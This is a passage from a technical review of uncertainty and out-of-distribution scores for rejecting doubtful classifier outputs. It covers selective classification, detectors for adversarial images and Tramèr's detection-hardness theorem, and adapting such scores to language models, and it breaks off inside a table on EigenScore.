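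The formula can include attacks as a second source of unfamiliar inputs, with their own ratio and weight, and still give one number. But an attacker can search for inputs that the detector scores as ordinary, so the ratio for attacks may change once the detector is in use.

### Why the usual measures can pick the wrong score

Franc and colleagues illustrated the trade-off with an artificial problem in which every input is a single number. Inputs from the three familiar classes follow bell curves centred at −1, 1 and 3. A quarter of all inputs are OOD, and these cluster tightly around 3, where the classifier is fairly sure of the third class. All the distributions are known, so r and g can be calculated exactly.

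They required the system to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, then compared the share of wrong answers among the familiar inputs it accepted:

| Score | Wrong answers | AUROC for OOD detection |
|---|---|---|
| Density ratio only | 15.7% | 0.88 |
| Weight of 0.2 | 14.3% | 0.86 |
| Chance of error only | Could not meet the limits | 0.76 |
| Weight chosen for these limits | 13.3% | – |

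The density ratio had the highest AUROC for detecting OOD inputs of the three fixed scores, but it let through more wrong answers than the score with a weight of 0.2. A researcher who chose between these two scores by that AUROC alone would have picked the one that was worse at filtering out wrong answers.

Franc and colleagues then combined real scores, again by adding one to a multiple of the other. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set, MSP combined with the nearest-neighbour distance did as well as the better of the two scores at both OOD detection and avoiding wrong answers. But each performance measure could use a different weight, and a weight that heavily favours one score almost reproduces that score, so the result doesn't show that one fixed weight works well for both tasks. At a setting that accepted 80% of familiar photographs, the error rate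 among them was 0.68% for MSP and 0.65% for the combination, a difference of about two photographs in 8,000.

### Estimating the ideal score

1 − MSP estimates the first part of the risk, but MSP may contain no information about the second part. Narasimhan and colleagues show this with a case in which a classifier has never seen one of the possible classes. Suppose there are three known classes and one unseen class. For one input, the true probabilities are 0.3 for each known class and 0.1 for the unseen one, and for another they are 0.1 for each known class and 0.7 for the unseen one. A classifier that divides all its probability among the known classes gives each of them 1/3 for both inputs, so the MSP is the same even though the second input is far more likely to belong to the unseen class.

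The density ratio is harder to estimate because it depends on where the OOD inputs come from. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024) proved in *SCOD* that no method that learns only from ordinary data can be guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every source of OOD inputs, however much ordinary data it has. The best rule can differ between two sources, but such a method learns the same rule for both.

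This is a worst-case result, so a training-free score can still work well on the unfamiliar inputs that turn up in practice. Assumptions about those inputs can also make the problem easier. For example, a distance score in effect assumes that OOD inputs are common wherever training inputs are rare. That works for photographs of unfamiliar surfaces but not for dogs whose features look like those of cats.

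Narasimhan and colleagues tested how much the choice of estimate matters. Their version for ordinary data estimates the chance of error as 1 − MSP and the density ratio as the inverse of an existing OOD score. They tried two such scores on an ImageNet network. One is the length of the feature vector, measured as the sum of its entries' absolute values. The other is the residual that ViM also uses, which is the part of the features outside the main directions of the training data.

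Half of the test images were unfamiliar, and accepting one of them carried three times the penalty of a wrong answer. The table gives the average penalty per accepted image, averaged over rejection rates, for three of the eight unfamiliar sets. Lower is better.

| Score | CelebA (faces) | Places365 | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.227 | 0.220 |
| Ideal formula with feature length | 0.337 | 0.261 | 0.270 |
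| Ideal formula with residual | 0.145 | 0.191 | 0.252 |

The formula had the lowest cost of all the methods on five of the eight sets when it used the residual, but it did worse than MSP on all eight when it used feature length. So the right formula helps little when the estimate of the density ratio is poor, and ordinary data alone isn't enough to tell which estimate is poor.

A third version learned the density ratio from an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images, such as a deployed system might record. In tests on CIFAR-100, it had the lowest cost on five of seven sets when the unfamiliar images in the mixture came from the same set as those in the test, even though they made up only 10% of the mixture. When they came from a different set, the version with feature length, which had seen no unfamiliar images, did better in seven of ten comparisons. This weakness also affected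 detectors trained on the wrong failures.

### SIRC

Xia and Bouganis proposed a compromise that relies on MSP unless the features are clearly unusual. They wanted to avoid a side effect of the usual OOD test, which counts every familiar input as good, even if the network misclassifies it. A method can therefore do better on the test by giving misclassified inputs higher scores.

In one experiment, the energy score separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than maximum softmax probability (MSP) did, using a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and iNaturalist as the unfamiliar set. The advantage disappeared when only correct predictions counted as good, with an AUROC of 0.941 for the energy score and 0.942 for MSP. The energy score's apparent lead came from giving mistakes scores closer to those of correct predictions.

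Their method, Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC), multiplies the doubt expressed by MSP by a factor that depends on a second score s₂:

score = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + e^(−b(s₂ − a)))

The second score, s₂, should be lower for unfamiliar inputs. Xia and Bouganis used either the length of the feature vector or the negative of the residual. They set a to three standard deviations below the average of s₂ on ordinary data, and b to 1 divided by that standard deviation, so SIRC needs no failure examples. If an input's s₂ is u standard deviations above the average (with u negative when s₂ is below it), the exponent becomes −(u + 3).

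| Input | MSP | u | Factor | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident, typical features | 0.95 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.05 |
| Confident, very unusual features | 0.95 | −5 | 8.39 | −0.42 |
| Doubtful, typical features | 0.60 | 0 | 1.05 | −0.42 |
| Nearly certain, very unusual features | 0.999 | −5 | 8.39 | −0.01 |

For most familiar inputs, the factor is close to 1 and the ranking hardly differs from MSP's. Very unusual features can make a confident prediction count as doubtful, as the second and third rows show. The last row shows a drawback of multiplying, because an MSP of 0.999 leaves so little doubt to multiply that the input gets the best score in the table despite its very unusual features. If the MSP is exactly 1, the second score has no effect.

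In the ideal formula, a high density ratio adds to the risk even if the chance of error is 0. Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues therefore conclude that SIRC isn't optimal in general. But SIRC limits the second score's influence, which helps when that score is unreliable, as the tests by Xia and Bouganis show. They averaged their results over five training runs of the ResNet-50. The table gives the share of bad inputs accepted when the threshold accepted 95% of correct predictions, with the residual as SIRC's second score.

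| Score | Ordinary mistakes | Nine unfamiliar sets, average | Similar ImageNet classes | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52.1% | 43.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% |
| Energy score | 69.8% | 35.3% | 68.7% | 29.1% |
| ViM | 78.1% | 38.1% | 80.3% | 0.3% |
| Residual alone | 96.5% | 79.0% | 96.8% | 20.9% |
| SIRC | 52.1% | 35.0% | 60.0% | 11.0% |

SIRC kept MSP's ability to detect mistakes and accepted fewer unfamiliar images on average. The energy score and ViM also accepted fewer unfamiliar images on average, but they accepted far more ordinary mistakes. On images from ImageNet classes similar to the 200 familiar ones, where the residual was almost useless, SIRC was about as good as MSP while ViM was much worse.

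Much of SIRC's gain came from the random noise set, a kind of input few real systems have to deal with. On the other eight sets, SIRC lowered the average from MSP's 41.6% to 38.0%. It brought no gain on the similar ImageNet classes.

### Two scores with two thresholds

Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that a single score can hardly reject both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Their system accepts an answer only if an OOD score and a confidence score each pass their own threshold. They use MSP for confidence and pair it with many different OOD scores.

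This can't be true in general, because the best rule under the ideal formula uses a single number. With exact values for r and g, two separate thresholds would do worse. Suppose the weight is 0.5 and the ideal rule rejects any risk above 0.5. An input with an error chance of 0.3 and a density ratio of 0.5 has a risk of 0.55 and should be rejected. A system that rejects error chances above 0.5 and ratios above 1 accepts it, because neither value is extreme. Lowering the ratio threshold to 0.4 would catch this input, but would also reject one with an error chance of 0.02 and a ratio of 0.6, whose risk is only 0.32.

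Real scores are not exact, however, and an OOD score is rarely on the same scale as a probability. The stronger argument for using two thresholds is that they combine two sources of information without converting one into the other. Each threshold depends only on how its own score ranks the inputs, so the scores don't need a common scale.

Li, Sha and colleagues measured the results in two ways. The first is F1, which combines two shares:

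- Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly classified.
- Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here multiplied by 100. Recall can't exceed the classifier's accuracy, so even a perfect detector would score only 87 with the CIFAR-100 network, whose accuracy was 77.3%. F1 also falls as the share of unfamiliar inputs rises, which makes values from different tests hard to compare.

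The second measure is the error rate among accepted inputs, averaged over different acceptance rates for familiar inputs. An accepted OOD image counts as an error. The table compares MSP alone with MSP plus a second score. It covers a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

| Network and scores | F1, near-OOD | F1, far-OOD | Average error, near-OOD | Average error, far-OOD |
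|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100: MSP alone | 67.42 | 57.03 | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| with Mahalanobis | 67.43 | 57.22 | 20.2% | 35.5% |
| with nearest-neighbour distance | 67.67 | 58.26 | 19.7% | 33.5% |
| with ViM | 67.46 | 58.94 | 19.8% | 32.1% |
| ImageNet: MSP alone | 70.55 | 79.05 | 24.1% | 9.8% |
| with Mahalanobis | 70.56 | 79.26 | 22.6% | 7.7% |
| with nearest-neighbour distance | 70.55 | 79.10 | 22.9% | 7.9% |
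| with ViM | 70.55 | 79.18 | 23.2% | 8.2% |

Adding the Mahalanobis distance as a second score helped more with far-OOD images than with near-OOD ones. On ImageNet, it cut the average error by about a fifth on far-OOD images and by 6% on near-OOD ones. F1 hardly changed on near-OOD images with either network.

SIRC and the formula of Narasimhan and colleagues, each used as a single score with one threshold, did less well in the same study. With the residual as the second component, both had slightly lower average error than MSP on CIFAR-100 and slightly higher average error on ImageNet.

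These comparisons are biased towards double scoring, though. The reported F1 uses the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images. If one threshold is so low that every input passes, only the other score matters, so the best pair can never do worse than the better score alone. The average error also uses the best pair, chosen separately for each share of familiar inputs accepted. Even pairing MSP with itself lowered the average error on near-OOD images slightly, from 20.26% to 20.24%, although the second copy adds no information. The settings of the individual scores also came from a search that used OOD validation images, so the comparison wasn't training-free.

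A fair test requires choosing the thresholds before seeing the test images. Li, Sha and colleagues did this once, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. They combined MSP with ReAct, an OOD score that limits unusually large activations before computing the output. They chose the thresholds using CIFAR-100 validation images, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar set, then tested them on CIFAR-100 test images and handwritten digits from MNIST.

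| Scores | F1 with validation thresholds | F1 with the best test thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The pair still outperformed ReAct alone by 1.1 points and MSP by 1.6. This is better evidence for using two scores than the larger comparison provides, but it comes from a single experiment with one pair of scores.

The choice of thresholds affected F1 more than adding a second score did. The thresholds that worked best on the validation images required an MSP of at least 0.927, but on the test images the best MSP threshold was 0.371, and the best ReAct threshold was also lower. Choosing the thresholds with unfamiliar images unlike those in the test set lowered the pair's F1 by 5.9 points, about five times its gain over ReAct alone.

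## Whether the scores detect adversarial inputs

Most tests of combined scores leave out adversarial attacks, where output scores and hidden-layer scores differ most. An attack succeeds if the network predicts a wrong class, whether with low or high confidence, but maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags the input only if confidence is low.

### Low-confidence and high-confidence attacks

The cat photograph from the first section has logits of 3 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for truck, which give an MSP of 0.84. If an attack stops as soon as "dog" takes the lead, with logits of 2, 2.1 and 0, the MSP falls to 0.49, and a detector based on MSP would probably reject the photograph. If the attack continues until the logits are −1, 6 and 0, the MSP rises to 0.997, which makes the attacked photograph look more trustworthy than the original.

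Capelli and colleagues tested MACS on two kinds of attack, using CIFAR-100 photographs. The basic iterative method (BIM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) take many small steps that increase the network's loss, and in these tests they produced confident errors. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) search for a small overall change just large enough to change the predicted class, and with the settings used here, the wrong class scored only slightly higher than the right one.

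The table gives the AUROC with ordinary photographs as the good inputs. The bad inputs are photographs that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

| Score | VGG16: C&W | DeepFool | BIM | PGD | ViT-B/16: C&W | DeepFool | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| MACS | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
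| Feature squeezing | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, trained on the same attack | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Mahalanobis, many layers, trained on the other attacks | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

MSP had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.96 on the low-confidence attacks but 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, on the high-confidence ones. DOCTOR, which uses the same probabilities, stayed within 0.02 of MSP throughout. MACS had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on the low-confidence attacks and 0.78 to 0.87 on the high-confidence ones.

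MACS has an advantage in detecting confident errors because some earlier layers may still indicate "cat" even when the network predicts "dog" with high confidence. It also uses the output layer, which helps it detect low-confidence attacks.

The network's confidence in its wrong answer depends on the attack's settings as well as its type. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network with several versions of C&W, each aimed at a particular wrong class. The network's average confidence in the wrong answer was 97% to 98%, compared with 73% for DeepFool. MSP's AUROC of 0.96 on C&W therefore applies to the settings that Capelli and colleagues chose, and MSP could do much worse with others. *Learning to Verify* (2026) also warns that output scores that take little compute may miss attacks that produce confident errors.

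### Is it enough to look inside the network?

The results of Capelli and colleagues only partly support their conclusion that methods based on hidden activations are more robust to attacks by design. On VGG16, the Mahalanobis distance in the last features uses hidden activations, but its AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.57, which is close to guessing. Feature squeezing uses only outputs, which it compares across several filtered copies of the image. It beat MACS on three of the four attacks on VGG16 but lost on three of the four on ViT-B/16. MSP may therefore be weak because it relies on a single output, a problem that a detector can avoid without reading the hidden layers.

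Training on attacks did not guarantee good detection either. *NeuroTrace* (2026) warns that detectors trained on attacks may generalise poorly to new ones, but the many-layer Mahalanobis detector transferred fairly well between these four attacks. Its lowest scores were on C&W, where it reached only 0.65 and 0.60 even after training on C&W itself, while MSP scored at least 0.95 with no training. The Mahalanobis detector performed worst on C&W and BIM, which belong to different confidence groups, so the network's confidence does not explain the pattern.

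A respectable AUROC can also leave many attacks undetected. At the threshold that accepts 95% of correctly classified photographs, these shares of the attacked photographs passed:

| Score | VGG16: C&W | DeepFool | BIM | PGD | ViT-B/16: C&W | DeepFool | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 30% | 19% | 82% | 85% | 30% | 30% | 69% | 71% |
| MACS | 50% | 36% | 77% | 73% | 30% | 23% | 51% | 53% |
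| Feature squeezing | 16% | 67% | 28% | 32% | 16% | 43% | 37% | 48% |

On VGG16, MACS missed about three quarters of the high-confidence attacks, slightly fewer than MSP, but it missed many more of the low-confidence attacks than MSP did. Its advantage over MSP was much clearer on ViT-B/16, though it still missed about half of the high-confidence attacks.

Detectors generally do worse against attackers who know how they work. Capelli and colleagues did not test MACS against such attackers.

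### Comparing outputs on filtered copies

Feature squeezing rests on the idea that an attack depends on fine details of the image that a person would not miss. The detector runs the network on the original image and on filtered copies, then measures how much the output probabilities change. If the network answers "dog" for the original and "cat" for a slightly smoothed copy, the image is suspicious. Xu and colleagues used three kinds of filter:

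- Reducing the number of colour levels, for example from 256 to 16 per colour channel.
- Replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it.
- Averaging patches of the image that look alike, even if they are not next to each other.

They tested the filters on eleven attacks, starting from 100 correctly classified images in each of three datasets. The CIFAR-10 network classified 2% of the attacked images correctly without a filter and 77% with a two-by-two-pixel median filter. The same filter lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95% to 89%, so most of them kept their label. It restored the right answer for 83% to 88% of the images attacked with C&W, but only 56% of those attacked with BIM.

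With several filters combined, the detector caught 98% of attacks on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, while rejecting about 5% of ordinary images. The method needs no access to hidden layers, but Capelli and colleagues point out that its success depends on choosing filters that suit the attacks. Xu and colleagues also considered attackers who know the detector. They concluded that the detector makes attacks considerably harder but cannot guarantee that they fail, and they left a fuller test to later work.

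Results also vary between networks. *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) compared feature squeezing with Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, which counts disagreeing neighbours at each layer. It also tested a version of the neighbour method that replaces the original activations with the outputs of small networks attached at several layers of the classifier. These small networks were trained on ordinary labelled images to pull each class together and push different classes apart.

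The table gives the average F1 over nine classifiers, for attacks that changed pixels by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. F1, shown on a scale of 0 to 100, combines the share of flagged images that are attacks with the share of attacks flagged. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the single-step attack described earlier.

| Method | FGSM | PGD | C&W | AutoAttack |
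|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 84.4 | 90.9 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| Deep k-Nearest Neighbors | 72.8 | 86.4 | 80.7 | 78.7 |
| The same, with the small networks | 76.9 | 91.7 | 86.6 | 83.6 |

Feature squeezing's F1 on C&W and AutoAttack varied widely between models, which its averages don't show. On images from six ImageNet classes, it was 98.9 on both attacks with a vision transformer, but only 13.2 and 10.2 with VGG16. The low scores are hard to interpret because Mizrahi and colleagues report the F1 at the best threshold they tried, and flagging every image would give an F1 of 66.7 if half of the images were attacked. They varied the threshold in fixed steps, so they may have missed a better one, and the true gap between the methods could be smaller than the difference in their averages.

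Choosing the best threshold on the test images also makes all the results somewhat optimistic. Mizrahi and colleagues did not test attackers who know about the detector.

### Rebuilding earlier layers from the last one

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, look for inconsistencies between a network's layers. They hypothesize that an attack's effect on the activations grows abruptly at a few layers instead of building up evenly. To test this, they compared images with harmlessly altered and attacked copies on 12 combinations of dataset and network, and measured how much the difference in activations grew from one stage of the network to the next. They used the harmless changes (crops, flips and random noise) to set a normal limit for each step. Only 4% of the harmlessly altered copies exceeded the limit at any step, compared with 88% of the attacked ones. In the attacked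 copies, the largest jump made up 70% of the total growth on average.

A detector in use doesn't have the clean version of an attacked image, so it must detect the jump another way. Yun and colleagues use ordinary, unlabeled images to train a small network for each of several earlier layers. Each network learns to reconstruct its layer's activations from those of the last hidden layer. If an attack makes the last layer's activations resemble those for a dog while an earlier layer's activations still resemble those for a cat, the reconstructed activations should differ from the real ones.

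The detector computes a squared error for each rebuilt layer and combines the errors:

suspicion = (log n − H) × log(average error)

Here n is the number of rebuilt layers. H is the entropy of the errors after softmax, which measures how evenly they are spread. If all the errors are equal, H is log n and the first factor is 0. If one layer has nearly all the error, H is close to 0 and the first factor is close to log n. Two inputs with three rebuilt layers show the effect:

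| Input | Errors | log n − H | Log of average error | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Attacked | 1.0, 6.0, 1.0 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The size of the errors matters more for detection than their concentration in a few layers. On CIFAR-10, removing the concentration factor lowered the average AUROC by only 1 percentage point, while removing the size factor lowered it by 10. So the detector's success only weakly supports the hypothesis behind its design.

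Rebuilding can't check the output layer, because there is no later layer to rebuild it from. The detector therefore computes a second score by changing the image in a few slight ways, learned from ordinary images so that the outputs for those images stay stable. This score measures how much the output changes relative to the hidden activations, and gives more weight to inputs on which the network is undecided. To combine the two scores, the detector expresses each as a number of standard deviations from its typical value on ordinary images, then adds the squares, so unusually low scores also count as suspicious.

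On a 110-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the combined detector's AUROC was at least 0.96 on FGSM, AutoAttack and Square, which uses only the network's outputs. The AUROC of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors was between 0.51 and 0.62 in the same tests, far worse than its results in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues would suggest. On ImageNet, the combined detector's AUROC was 0.98 on FGSM, almost 1 on PGD and 0.91 on C&W.

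The combined detector's lead over MACS is less clear than it appears from these figures. Both methods were tested with a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100, under nearly the same limit on pixel changes. On PGD attacks, the combined detector had an AUROC of 0.85 and MACS had 0.87. On C&W attacks, the combined detector had almost 1 and MACS had 0.95. The two studies trained their networks separately and may have used different attack settings, so small differences mean little.

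### False alarms and changed conditions

A detector that checks every input has to keep false alarms rare. Yun and colleagues report the share of attacks detected on CIFAR-10 at fixed false-alarm rates, again with changes of up to 8 brightness levels:

| Attack | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 84.8% | 94.1% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| C&W | 90.5% | 96.5% |
| AutoAttack | 88.9% | 89.9% |

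In a separate FGSM test, detection fell from 87% at 5% false alarms to 58% at 1%.

The AutoAttack row conflicts with the AUROC of 0.9999 that Yun and colleagues report for the same attack, network and dataset. The detector caught only 93.9% of the attacks even at a 50% false-alarm rate. AUROC is the detection rate averaged over all false-alarm rates, so here it can be at most 0.97. The two results must come from different test conditions, and the lower one is safer to rely on.

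The threshold also depends on the conditions of use. Yun and colleagues set it to give 5% false alarms on clean photographs, then applied it to photographs that had been altered but not attacked. They also recalculated it using ordinary photographs with the same alteration.

| Alteration | False alarms, original threshold | False alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
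| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Random noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

A new threshold solves the false-alarm problem if the operator knows that conditions have changed and can collect suitable images. But a threshold that accepts pixelated photographs may also let more attacks through, and the study doesn't report detection rates at the new thresholds. Some of the original alarms may have been useful, since networks often misclassify heavily degraded photographs.

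The detector does not react to just any small change in an image. Random noise of up to 8 brightness levels, the same limit as for the attacks, left the false-alarm rate at 4.5% among images whose predicted class stayed the same. Noise of up to 32 levels raised it to 17.5%.

Yun and colleagues tested attackers who know the detector. At a 5% false alarm rate, the network kept its correct answer or the detector raised an alarm in only 21% to 23% of cases. The figure was 93% when the network's training included attacks, but that protection requires failure examples.

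Replacing the classifier also means changing any detector that uses its hidden activations. The new network may have layers of different sizes, and even in layers of the same size, the activations are arranged differently. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained a detector on attacks and adapted it to new networks by learning to translate the new networks' activations. This worked better overall than training a new detector from scratch, including against attackers who know the detector, although training from scratch was competitive when very little data was available. A score fitted only on ordinary data avoids part of this problem, because the operator can refit it without generating new attacks.

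### A limit on how well detection can work

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change up to some size can be turned into a classifier that withstands every change up to half that size. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an attack than to classify the attacked image correctly, even though the detector only has to refuse an answer.

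The theorem treats the classifier and its detector as one system that gives each input a label or rejects it. For an ordinary image x, the system is robust at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

1. It accepts x and labels it correctly.
2. It either rejects or correctly labels every input within distance ε of x.

Suppose someone changes x by at most ε/2, producing x′. The new classifier first runs the system on x′. If the system accepts x′, the classifier uses the system's label for x′. Otherwise, it searches the inputs within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for that input.

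The search always succeeds, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x′ and the system accepts it. The label is also always correct, because any input the search finds is within ε/2 of x′, and therefore within ε of x, and the system correctly labels every input it accepts within that distance. A system that withstands changes of 8 brightness levels therefore yields a classifier that withstands changes of 4.

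Tramèr compares this with error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each 0 as 000 and each 1 as 111. The receiver can detect up to two wrong digits, because it takes three errors to turn one valid message into the other. But the receiver can correct only one wrong digit, by choosing the nearest valid message, as when 010 becomes 000.

Conversely, a classifier that withstands changes of ε/2 can be turned into a detector for changes of ε. The detector rejects an input if any other input within ε/2 of it gets a different label.

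Both constructions are far too slow for practical use because they search a huge number of possible images. Tramèr argues that they still matter because nobody knows how to make classifiers more robust by using more computing time. On CIFAR-10, classifiers trained on attacks can classify every attacked training image correctly, but they misclassify many new ones. This suggests they lack data, and building a classifier from a detector requires no data beyond what the detector used.

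A very strong detection claim should therefore be as surprising as the matching claim about a classifier. To compare them, Tramèr calculates a lower bound on the accuracy that a detector's results imply:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + classifier's ordinary error rate)

The published results for the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues implied at least 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 20 brightness levels. The best classifier available to Tramèr reached 59% at half that distance. For feature squeezing on ImageNet, with a different measure of distance, the figures were 67% and 54%. The results for 12 of the 14 detectors he examined implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, mainly because most of the studies had tested a few fixed attacks, while the theorem requires the detector to withstand every possible change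 within the distance.

The same calculation applies to the PGD result of Yun and colleagues. With 5% false alarms, 0.7% of attacks missed and an ordinary error rate of 7.5%, the implied accuracy is at least 87% for changes of up to 8 levels. Tramèr reports a best classifier result of 79% at 4 levels. The higher figure is not a breakthrough, because Yun and colleagues' own test with informed attackers shows that the high detection rate doesn't extend to every attack.

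Results for methods with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. One classifier is guaranteed to be correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images under changes of up to 4 levels, and one detector's guarantee covers 37% of images under changes of up to 8 levels.

The theorem applies to both output scores and hidden-layer scores, because the proof doesn't depend on how the detector decides. It doesn't rule out a score that reliably catches particular attacks. It also doesn't cover attacks that replace a patch of the image, because the proof requires two changes of size ε/2 to add up to a change of at most ε, and the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't guarantee this.

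## Whether the approach carries over to language models

Researchers designed most of the scores described so far for networks that choose one label from a fixed list. A language model instead generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. Each prediction is a classification over the whole vocabulary, so every token has a softmax probability. Every layer also produces activations for every token, usually called hidden states. Language models therefore provide the values needed for output scores and hidden-layer scores, but much of what those values are normally compared with is missing.

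### What changes when the output is text

An output score has to combine many token probabilities into one number. A common choice for an answer of T tokens is:

score = (1/T) × sum over tokens t of log p(token t)

Perplexity is e raised to the negative of the average log probability of the tokens, so low perplexity means high confidence. The score measures how predictable the wording was. A model might divide its probability between "Paris" and "It is Paris" although both answers are right. It might also give a high probability to every token of a fluent but false statement, which researchers call a hallucination.

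The earlier scores apply unchanged to a language model that sorts text into classes, such as positive and negative reviews. Free text has no classes, so there are no class means for a Mahalanobis detector and no class profiles for MACS. Fitting one Gaussian to all the training texts is a poor substitute, because their hidden features can form separate groups and the single mean can lie between them, where there are few training texts. *Rainproof* (2022) plotted the hidden features of translation models and found several such groups.

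It is also unclear what counts as in-distribution. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the training data of general-purpose models are extremely large and usually not public. The paper's distance score uses reference tokens from answers that meet a correctness criterion, so it needs graded answers and is not training-free.

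The table shows what can replace each ingredient.

| Ingredient | In an image classifier | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Reference activations | Training images | Texts from a chosen domain |
| Class means | One mean per class | One Gaussian for the domain and one for general text |
| Agreement with labelled neighbours | Labels of similar training images | Agreement between several answers to the same question |
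| Usual path for the predicted class | Average map of that class | Length and turning of the answer's own path |

Another obstacle is that many language models do not expose their hidden layers to users, which is why *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) avoids using them. Only the provider of such a model could compute the scores below.

### Distance from a chosen domain

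A domain is easy to define for a model that does only one job. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, studied a model trained to summarise BBC news articles. They averaged the last-layer hidden states over all tokens of an article to get one vector z. They then fitted one Gaussian to the vectors of 10,000 BBC articles and another to those of 10,000 general web texts. With the sign used here, their version of the relative Mahalanobis score is:

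score = −(d_BBC(z) − d_web(z))

Here d_BBC and d_web are the scaled distances from the two Gaussians. As with images, the subtraction removes most of what is unrelated to the domain. A second version computes the same score from the hidden states of the summary. Neither version needs examples of bad summaries, but both use the web texts as a sample of what lies outside the domain.

The table gives the AUROC of the summary version, with BBC test articles as the good inputs.

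| Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Plain distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Measured by perplexity, the CNN and Daily Mail articles appeared slightly more trustworthy than the BBC ones, even though the model sometimes summarised a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted".

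In a similar test with an English-French translation model, however, the relative distance had an AUROC of only 0.39 on legal texts, meaning that they usually scored as more familiar than the ordinary test sentences. The score therefore failed to detect the new source, but accepting the legal texts would have suited someone who only wanted good translations, because the model translated them very well.

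Ren and colleagues also tested selective generation, which means using the scores to decide which summaries to withhold. People rated summaries from four of the collections on a scale from 1 to 5. Kendall's τ measures how well a score agrees with these ratings. It is roughly the share of summary pairs that have the same order under both the score and the ratings, minus the share that have opposite orders.

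| Score | BBC articles only | All four collections |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Within the familiar domain, the distance was almost unrelated to summary quality. It became useful when the test included unfamiliar texts, many of which the model summarised badly. Image classifiers show the same pattern.

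Distance also predicted correctness poorly in more recent tests on reasoning problems. *LPDS* (2026) used a question's distance from a reference set to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. On three sets of problems, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.58.

### Disagreement between several answers

EigenScore needs no reference texts at all. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, proposed it on the assumption that a model gives similar answers when it has the relevant information and varied ones when it does not. The procedure is:

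1. Generate K answers to the same question, choosing tokens partly at random. Chen and colleagues used K = 10.
2. For each answer, take the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer, and subtract from it the average of its own entries.
3. Build a K-by-K matrix Σ. The entry for answers i and j is the sum of the products of matching entries in their two vectors.
4. Add a small constant α (0.001) to each diagonal entry and compute the eigenvalues λ₁ to λ_K of the result.

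With the sign reversed so that higher means more trustworthy, the score is:

score = −(1/K) × (sum over i of log λ_i)

Each eigenvalue measures how far the answers extend in one direction. If all the answers have the same hidden state, only one eigenvalue is large. The others are close to 0, so their logarithms are strongly negative and the score is high. The table shows this for two answers whose vectors have length 1.

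| Sum of products for the two vectors | Eigenvalues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 2.001 and 0.001 | 3.11 |
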